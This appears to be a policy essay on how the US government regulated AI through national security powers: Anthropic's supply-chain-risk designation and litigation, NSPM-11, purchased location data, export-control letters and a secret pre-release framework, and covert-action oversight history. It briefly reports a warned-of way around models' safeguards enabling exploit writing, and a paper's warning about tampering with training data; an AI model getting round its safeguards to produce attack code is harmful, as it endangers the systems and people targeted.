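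The memo argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of the model in an operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

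### Two statutes and two results

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers purchases for national security systems and defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the use of the second law.

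On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the first law and the Constitution. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the designation did not meet the statutory definition. The evidence showed that once a model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, and the government had largely given up its claim of a back door. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose any AI vendor it likes, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing a different one.

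On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 Act requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. It therefore did not matter that there was no kill switch, since the Pentagon could not keep using the old version for ever. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects that this treats open licensing terms as sabotage.

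Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the same ground. She read the list of verbs as describing subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree or risk designation. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against sabotage, but the text gives the majority some support, because it uses "any person" where the older statute uses "an adversary". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute's narrower definition.

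The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority's account, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it, and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. That is good evidence that the refused clause was the trigger, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated civilian business, when moving the work to another supplier would have ended the contractual problem.

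Using both laws was ordinary legal caution and does not show channel shopping, but the result resembles it. A designation that failed under the narrower definition survived under the broader one, and for now it stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

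### The contract clauses in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 came three months after the designation and turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the demand as barring suppliers from doing these things to a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval.

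Any army would want such a clause, since a targeting system that a supplier can switch off from abroad endangers the soldiers who rely on it. But the clause also makes safety problems harder to fix. A developer that found a serious flaw in a fielded model could not correct it until the government agreed, and the people deciding might be in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, so Claude Gov already met most of the requirement. The clause therefore addresses the fear in Michael's memo better than it addresses the restrictions that started the dispute, because those restrictions depend on the customer's promise, which does not give the supplier any power to prevent a breach.

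The termination provision comes closer to those restrictions. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can terminate for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience normally means that the supplier has done nothing wrong and is paid for completed work. Termination for default treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can leave it owing money.

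Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. One refusal is presumably not a pattern, but the quoted text gives no number and leaves unclear whether public criticism counts. A cautious supplier will probably avoid refusing twice. Waivers last at most one year, so an exception can't become permanent through neglect. Agencies must report waivers to the White House, which is part of the same branch of government that wants the system.

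### Choosing the supplier with the fewest limits

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to use AI from many suppliers and to adopt new models quickly. Nguyen presents this as protection against dependence on one company, which is a good reason by itself. The policy also weakens each supplier's bargaining position over terms of use.

Suppose a buyer values a supplier's model at V and loses L because the contract rules out some uses. The buyer prefers the supplier with the highest V − L, so supplier A can keep its limits against supplier B only if

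V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub> > L<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>.

The buyer will choose A only if A's lead in quality is worth more to it than the extra uses B would allow. In an invented example, A's model is worth 100 to the buyer, but its limits reduce that to 85. The buyer would still prefer it to a model from B that has no limits and is worth 80. If B's model improved to 90, the buyer would choose B, even though A's model would still be better apart from its limits.

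Switching takes time and work, so a supplier can at first hold out for longer than this suggests. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it. Over a longer period, interchangeable models leave each company little room to insist on anything its competitors do not. If every supplier has to apply the same limits, L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub> are equal and the buyer gains nothing by switching. Legislation could impose such limits. The January order instead made "any lawful use" a condition of every contract.

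The designation adds a penalty that the formula leaves out. A company that loses a contract loses the revenue from it, but Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it faced cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes other US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A supplier deciding whether to ask for a limit now also has to consider the risk to its civilian business.

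The Pentagon turned to other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal to provide it with AI within hours of the break with Anthropic. This does not prove that OpenAI accepted fewer limits. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but outsiders could not easily check his claim.

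Some people in the industry still care about such terms despite competition. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. If staff at several companies insisted on the same restriction, the buyer would have fewer alternative suppliers, but this would be much less dependable than a statute.

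### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's case against supplier limits is strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither voters nor soldiers choose an AI company's board. If suppliers' usage policies governed operations, the rules for an air strike could depend on whose software the unit had bought, and the company could change those rules for commercial reasons. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions, a condition no commander could plan around.

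Anthropic accepted most of the principle. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He defended the two restrictions partly as statements about what the product could safely do, which a supplier can make without claiming authority over military decisions. This defence suits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance, where the greater fear is that Claude would be effective.

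An "all lawful uses" clause limits the government only where some other law does. The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive on them does not ban them, and the department can rewrite it. NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance likewise depends on what other laws forbid. The executive's own lawyers also make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in opinions that nobody outside the executive can read.

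The government is right that a company is poorly suited to set these limits, but that does not mean anyone else has set them. Nguyen, who wants Congress to legislate, writes that the dispute did not settle whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress sets the limits. A vote in Congress would answer the democratic objection and bind every supplier's customer equally.

Congress needs information about exempted AI, and suppliers are one of the few sources outside the executive. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Presidents have long claimed a right to protect confidential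 advice, and some requests will involve real secrets. But if applied widely, the order would let the executive use its contracts to control what legislators learn about AI that is already exempt from the ordinary rules.

### Buying what the government would otherwise have to compel

A requirement that an agency use data lawfully can leave out important protections when the agency buys the data. Phone apps and advertising networks collect people's locations, and brokers combine them with other records and sell the results. An agency can subscribe to such a database without naming a suspect or showing a judge any evidence, and the people in the database will not normally find out.

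The law would be much stricter if the agency demanded similar records from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past location records from a mobile network. Federal law also limits when phone and internet companies can voluntarily give customer records to the government, but it generally does not stop an app from selling location data to a broker, or the broker from selling it to an agency.

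An agency can legally obtain much the same information by compelling disclosure or by buying it. To use the second legal channel, it only has to pay for a subscription, and it avoids having to apply to a judge, wait for a decision and risk refusal. The agency may have bought the data for innocent reasons, such as studying the movements of foreign troops, but once it had the database, it would face no new legal barrier to searching for one American's visits to a clinic or a mosque.

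The government holds that buying something on the open market is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. It said it kept US location data separate and that staff needed special approval to search it, which they had received five times in two and a half years.

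*Carpenter* concerned compelled records, and the Court described its ruling as narrow, so it is defensible to read the case as not covering purchased data. A practical argument for this reading is that if a foreign intelligence service can buy the same database, a rule that stops only American agencies does not protect anyone's secrets from that service. The opposing view is that the Court was concerned with what a long record of someone's movements reveals, and a purchased record reveals the same things. An expert panel advising the director of national intelligence came close to this view in a report declassified in 2023, which warned that commercial data now included sensitive information on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all.

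Until recently, labour also limited what could be done with purchased data. Commercial datasets are huge and untidy, and they often identify a phone rather than its owner. Analysts had to work out where each phone was kept overnight, match it with purchases or social media accounts, and read the results, so a small team could cover only a few targets. A language model can write the database queries, match the records and summarise each person's life in a paragraph for a whole city. Because the labour limit was never set by statute, it disappeared without any change in the law.

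Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. This capability does not show that the Pentagon has done so, but Patel's concern explains why the two sides fought over a clause that might have looked redundant. Amodei had told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If buying and analysing data on millions of people is lawful, an "all lawful uses" clause permits it, while a ban on mass surveillance of Americans could forbid it.

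Both gaps would apply to the tool that joins phone, travel and payment records. An intelligence office could run it on purchased data inside a national security system, where M-25-21 requires no impact assessment, and a supplier that had set no usage limits would have no grounds to object. Each step could be lawful and have an ordinary explanation, but together they would let the office search the records without any outsider having a say beforehand.

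The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records from brokers if they would need legal process to demand those records from the original company. The US House passed it in April 2024 by 219 to 199, despite objections from the Biden administration, which argued that foreign adversaries and private companies would remain free to buy the data. The Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced in 2023, would have combined similar limits with wider changes to intelligence law, but it did not pass either.

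A bill of this kind applies the rule to the information itself, so an agency cannot avoid it by changing how it obtains the data. It would not cover data that an agency already holds or that anyone can read online. It also would not restrict which AI supplier an agency chooses, though that choice would matter less if the agency had less data to put into the model.

### An early warning about commercial models

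*Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate about dual-use AI had concentrated on whether models could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and had neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies were already using AI. It warned that personal information in commercial models' training data could contribute to military targeting, that nobody had a reliable way to prevent this, and that hostile states could exploit the same models. It also warned that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, for instance by tampering with training data. The paper suggested that it might be necessary to separate both military AI and personal data from commercial models altogether.

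Policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Claude Gov entered service about five months after the paper appeared, and NSPM-11 now favours adapting commercial models. Reports about the Maduro operation suggest that a commercial developer's technology played a part in a sensitive military action. The dispute also supports the paper's doubts about prevention, because the developer's remaining restrictions depended on a customer it could not observe.

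The evidence on security is more mixed. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That comparison doesn't establish that any such model is safe enough for targeting.

Full separation would probably also weaken outside scrutiny, a drawback that the paper's proposal makes easy to overlook. A model that a state built only for its own forces would contain less of the public's data if its makers chose the training material carefully, but it would probably also escape most of the civilian duties that now apply to armies indirectly, through their suppliers. Without new rules on testing and data for the exempt channel, separation would move the whole model to where outsiders can see least.

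## When governments regulate civilian AI through national security powers

The exemptions so far mostly concern AI that security agencies use themselves. A government can also use national security powers to regulate AI that companies sell to everyone else, which often frees it from duties that ordinary regulators have. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 with export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad.

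### Ordinary rulemaking and export controls

A US agency that wants to issue a rule that binds companies normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It must publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and explain the final version. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. In an emergency, the agency can skip the comment stage if it has good cause, but the courts can still review what it did.

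Under the heading *Administrative procedure*, 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the government's export control work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from both the public comment procedure and the chapter on judicial review, except in some penalty cases. The president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, but a letter to a single company does not amend them and so does not require this notice. The 1979 export law had a similar exemption, but its section in the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also said that Congress wanted controls to go out for public comment first wherever practicable. The 2018 section has no such statement.

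Courts keep a small role. A company can still bring constitutional claims, for instance that a control punishes speech or denies due process. It can also argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers, but this is hard to prove. In the D.C. Circuit case *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a company that runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang disputed the forced-labour finding that had put it on an export blacklist. To win, it had to show that the department had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit in the law, and it failed to get an injunction. Under that test, the department can win even when its reading of the statute is doubtful. Moloney (2025) accepts that the blacklist protects national security, but finds that it often lacks transparency and proposes that officials give listed companies a justification based on facts.

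### The June order and the Anthropic letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

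Under section 3(c), officials cannot treat that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But this limits only what they can do under the order, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not separate foreign users from American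 ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview before release and had worked with it to reduce the risks. This early access did not protect the company, though the episode did not test the framework, which did not exist yet.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that a US company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The firm thinks the public record gives a factual basis for the Commerce Department's fear of foreign military intelligence.

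Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, though he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review because it didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates a licence requirement.

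### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fit well. One was a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his letter also barred Canadians and Germans. The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, which permits interim controls on emerging technology. The section provides for an interagency process to identify such technology, with a notice and comment period, and a challenger could question whether that process had identified Fable and Mythos.

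A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over such access. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, but the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

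The critics have the better reading of the law, but under the test in *Changji* that might not be enough to win. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the company no longer needed most of what it had asked the court to do. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may bring faster and better results than litigating. That is sensible advice for one business, but if every business follows it, no court will decide whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

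### From Anthropic to OpenAI

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and general access resumed on 1 July.

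Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July.

No order bound OpenAI. Later that month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had taken over from developers the choice of who gets early access. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases. But when Kessler was asked at the House hearing how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

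The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, and his answer also bears on this weakness. The threat of an export letter makes it riskier for developers to decline, but their participation is then less voluntary.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish the text. An official conceded that the document was unclassified and added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, alleges that selected AI companies have seen the text while Congress and the public have not.

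The government refused to release anything on 30 October, despite an agreement in September about which records it would search for. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
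- 28 letters and emails to AI developers, naming partners cleared for early access to a model.

One ground for withholding the framework is the exemption for national security information, which by law covers only classified documents. This is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The agency may have classified the framework after someone requested it, which is allowed, or the official may have been wrong.

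Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, and makes the argument at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the government set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public gets the model. In his account, the government's actions against Anthropic serve as the penalty for refusing.

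The index supports him on one point. The messages naming approved partners begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing users five weeks before the written framework was finished. The government also says the names came from customer lists the companies submitted. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them, which is more cooperative than "dictating" but still leaves the final decision with officials.

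Some of Conner's questions cannot be answered without the framework's text. One is which models the framework covers. Without knowing that, a developer outside the talks can't tell whether its next model will need review. Conner also asks who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the government's 30 days are exclusive, an American developer might have to keep a new model from Britain's official testers until the 30 days are over.

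| | Ordinary rule | Export-control letter | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Everyone | The company, unless it leaks | The government and selected companies |
| Comment beforehand | Open to anyone | Not required | No public comment |
| Reasons | Required | Not required | Unknown |
| Challenge in court | Full review | Constitutional claims and plain breaches of the statute | Unclear, because companies formally consent |

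### Private arrangements and the September accord

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that, in addition to the confidential framework, the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Companies were also proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. A government that is both regulator and customer can use either role to reward a developer for agreeing, and outsiders cannot see either bargain.

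The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more open. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

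Like the framework, the accord depends on consent. But because its dates are public, a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. Oddly, the companies must choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can measure a company only against a standard it has seen, and outsiders will gain little from the accord if the standards stay as private as the framework.

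### The case for the security channel

Speed is the best argument for export controls. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and a model that writes working attack code can do harm within hours. A full public explanation might also have taught attackers how to get around the safeguards. Secrecy can make sense for the threshold too. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can keep their training under a published limit on computing power, and a classified test of abilities is harder to game.

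The administration also had few alternatives. An article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit scheme without a statutory basis. Export law was at least an existing power that Congress had granted for security purposes. The Harvard essay considered sanctions law and found it an even weaker basis. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

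These reasons justify delaying an explanation, but not withholding it forever. The emergency exception in ordinary rulemaking already lets agencies act quickly while remaining subject to judicial review, and judges can read classified evidence in private. Secrecy is also harder to justify for the seven-page framework than for the NSA's test, because companies can presumably follow a procedure without learning the threat intelligence behind it.

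### The case against it

Without a public standard, a developer has to guess what officials want, and it will tend to give them more than the law requires to be safe. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

Equal treatment is also hard to check when the partner list is secret. A bank with early access to a strong model can fix its software before attackers get the same model, while a competitor left off the list has to wait. Conner worries that a president could favour an ally or a company in which his family has invested, though his examples are hypothetical. Retaliation is a fair question because the administration was fighting Anthropic over its Pentagon contract at the time, but OpenAI had a Pentagon deal and still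 had to limit its release.

A company also has little chance to contest the decision. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin could compare the government's reasons with its evidence, but a judge reviewing an export letter without stated reasons has much less to compare.

### Whether this was channel shopping

The test of whether only the label changed gives a mixed result. The national security label partly fits the June letter, because keeping a hacking tool from foreign intelligence services is a normal aim of export control. It fits much less well when officials help choose which American organisations may use a model.

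No new rule had tightened an older legal channel before the letter was sent, so that warning sign is absent. The reported flaw in the safeguards is also an ordinary explanation for the timing.

The choice of channel fails the test of who made the decision, because the Commerce Department acted without interagency sign-off and no court, legislature or independent regulator approved the letter or, as far as the public record shows, the framework.

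The letter had only a weak equivalent overseer, the House committee. The committee questioned Kessler in public about five weeks later and can influence his budget, but it could not have restored access in June. The framework cannot be judged on this test because its seven pages might contain an appeal and an outside reviewer, or neither.

The public record does not show that officials chose export controls because they bring less scrutiny. Officials had no ordinary licensing power to avoid, though they could have asked Congress for one. Commerce's next steps may provide better evidence. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical criteria in a holding category of the export regulations, which would still skip public comment but would let every developer read the rule. If the department keeps sending private letters after it knows which abilities worry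 it, speed will no longer explain the choice.

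## What the oversight of US covert action shows about exemptions

The export letter to Anthropic is six months old, and the reasons for it may stay private for years. Covert action, meaning secret government efforts to influence events abroad, has a much longer record, since Congress has regulated it since 1974. Officials have at times moved work to where the rules did not apply, and Congress has then rewritten them.

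### The first rules, 1974 to 1981

The law that created the CIA in 1947 let it perform "other functions and duties" that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, might direct. Presidents took this as permission for covert action, and for almost thirty years no statute required them to tell Congress about it. President Eisenhower, for example, could authorise the 1953 coup in Iran without informing any legislator (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, written for Congress's research service).

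In 1974 a congressman revealed that the Nixon administration had told the CIA to spend millions of dollars to keep Salvador Allende from winning an election in Chile. Congress responded with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president made a "finding" that the operation was important to national security, and required timely notice to congressional committees.

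*Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) gives the fullest legal history of what followed. Chesney points out that the test was so vague that no real proposal would fail it. The amendment worked through procedure instead. A president who had made a finding could not later deny knowing about the operation, and so had a personal reason to refuse a reckless one. The committees could not veto an operation, but they could try to block its funding, and notice of a programme in Angola soon led Congress to cut off its funds.

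The amendment was too broad because it covered everything the CIA did abroad except work intended solely to gather intelligence. The committees and the executive dealt with this by letting one general finding cover many minor operations. The amendment was also too narrow because it applied only to the CIA.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 extended the requirement to report to Congress to cover other significant intelligence activities, including collection. In 1981 President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 required a presidential finding for covert action by any agency, though a president can rewrite an executive order.

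In 1981 the Army set up its own secret unit, the Intelligence Support Activity, because the CIA had failed to supply the intelligence needed for a rescue during the Tehran hostage crisis. Within about a year the Pentagon's inspector general found that the unit lacked proper oversight. "We seem to have created our own CIA," wrote Frank Carlucci, the deputy defence secretary, who gave the unit thirty days to find a more accountable structure. The unit's 1983 charter made the Army's general counsel responsible for keeping Congress informed. The Army had an ordinary operational reason for creating the unit, but in doing so it opened a second channel for secret work.

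### Iran-Contra

Meanwhile, the Reagan administration was backing the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress restricted this support through a series of spending laws known as the Boland Amendments. The 1982 version barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The 1984 version also covered any other "agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities", and barred even indirect support for the Contras' military operations.

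The work moved to the staff of the National Security Council, where Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North arranged arms deliveries through private middlemen. The money came from foreign governments, private donors and, later, the profits of secret arms sales to Iran.

A central legal dispute was whether the 1984 ban covered the NSC staff. A lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised in 1985 that it did not, because the staff existed to advise the president and was not an intelligence agency. Defenders also argued that Congress's control of spending did not extend to money it had never appropriated. Critics answered that whether a body was "involved" in intelligence depended on what it did, not its name, and that Executive Order 12333 gave the NSC the job of directing covert action. In 1987, the majority on the congressional committees that investigated the affair sided with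 the critics, over the minority's dissent.

The critics' reading is better, because a staff that arranges weapons for rebels is involved in intelligence activities, whatever its normal job. But Congress didn't name the NSC, though it could have, and doubt about whether the NSC was covered lasted long enough for the operation to run.

The four questions used earlier to tell channel shopping from specialisation point to channel shopping here as strongly as they did for the Texas detention transfers. The activity stayed the same, the move followed a ban, the officials restricted by the ban chose the new channel, and no committee was watching it.

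The Iranian side of the affair shows how little Congress could rely on an informal promise. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes the "Casey Accords", an agreement between the Senate intelligence committee and CIA director William Casey on how he would report covert action. In 1986 the two sides extended it to include advance notice of the first supply of significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. They reportedly did so several months after Reagan had signed a secret finding that authorised sending missiles to Iran.

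Casey may also have used a foreign government as a channel. Chesney relays the journalist Bob Woodward's account that Casey asked Saudi intelligence to target Mohammed Hussein Fadlallah, a cleric linked to Hezbollah, after a plan to train Lebanese units against terrorists collapsed. In this account, Casey had no further authorisation from the president and did not notify Congress. In 1985, a car bomb near Fadlallah's home in Beirut killed dozens of people but left him unharmed. Chesney treats Casey's role as an allegation.

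### The 1991 statute

Congress replaced the Hughes-Ryan rules in 1991. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the US role is not meant to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must find that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. Several clauses cover routes that officials had used in the 1980s.

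| Route | Rule since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Moving work to the NSC staff | The rules cover every "department, agency, or entity" of the government |
| Approving an operation after the event | A finding must be in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency, and cannot cover what has already happened |
| Using foreign governments or private middlemen | The finding must state whether third parties will take a significant part |
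| Spending money Congress did not appropriate | No agency may spend any funds available to it on covert action without a finding |

The definition of covert action depends on an activity's purpose and whether the government means to hide its role. This is better than a list of agencies because officials can no longer avoid oversight by moving the work to another office.

The rules on notice are weaker. The president must normally report a finding to the two intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight". The president can also give no prior notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Reformers wanted a 48-hour limit on such delays, but the statute does not contain one.

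Congress tightened these rules in 2010. A president who tells only the Gang of Eight about a finding must now give the other committee members a general description of it, and after 180 days must either show them the finding or restate the reasons for secrecy. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) say the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with colleagues. Defenders reply that the eight can still object to the president or try to withhold money. They can, but a legislator who can't ask an expert whether an operation is legal is poorly placed to object to it.

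### What counts as a traditional military activity

The statute excludes several kinds of activity from its definition of covert action, including those whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The exclusion that has caused the most trouble covers "traditional" military activities and "routine support" to them. The statute defines neither term. Their accepted meaning comes from committee reports, which legislators write to explain a bill to their colleagues and which Congress does not vote on.

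Chesney traces three versions of the explanation, all attached to the same statutory words.

1. In its first report, in 1990, the Senate intelligence committee described traditional military activities as almost any use of uniformed forces, provided that the United States meant to acknowledge its role. As Chesney observes, this left the exclusion with nothing to do, because an acknowledged operation was never covert action in the first place.
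2. The Pentagon objected, fearing for its deception and peacetime psychological operations. House and Senate negotiators then agreed that an unacknowledged operation could qualify if the military commanded it and carried it out, and if an open US operation was under way or would follow immediately. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, mainly for other reasons.
3. Talks resumed in early 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, and by June the Senate committee and the White House had agreed to relax the condition on timing. It was now enough for open hostilities to be "anticipated".

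Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, sets out the resulting test. An unacknowledged operation is a traditional military activity if it meets four conditions:

- US military personnel conduct it.
- A US military commander directs and controls it.
- It relates to hostilities involving US forces that are either ongoing or anticipated. "Anticipated" means that the president or the defence secretary has approved both the activity and operational planning for hostilities.
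- The US role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government means to acknowledge it.

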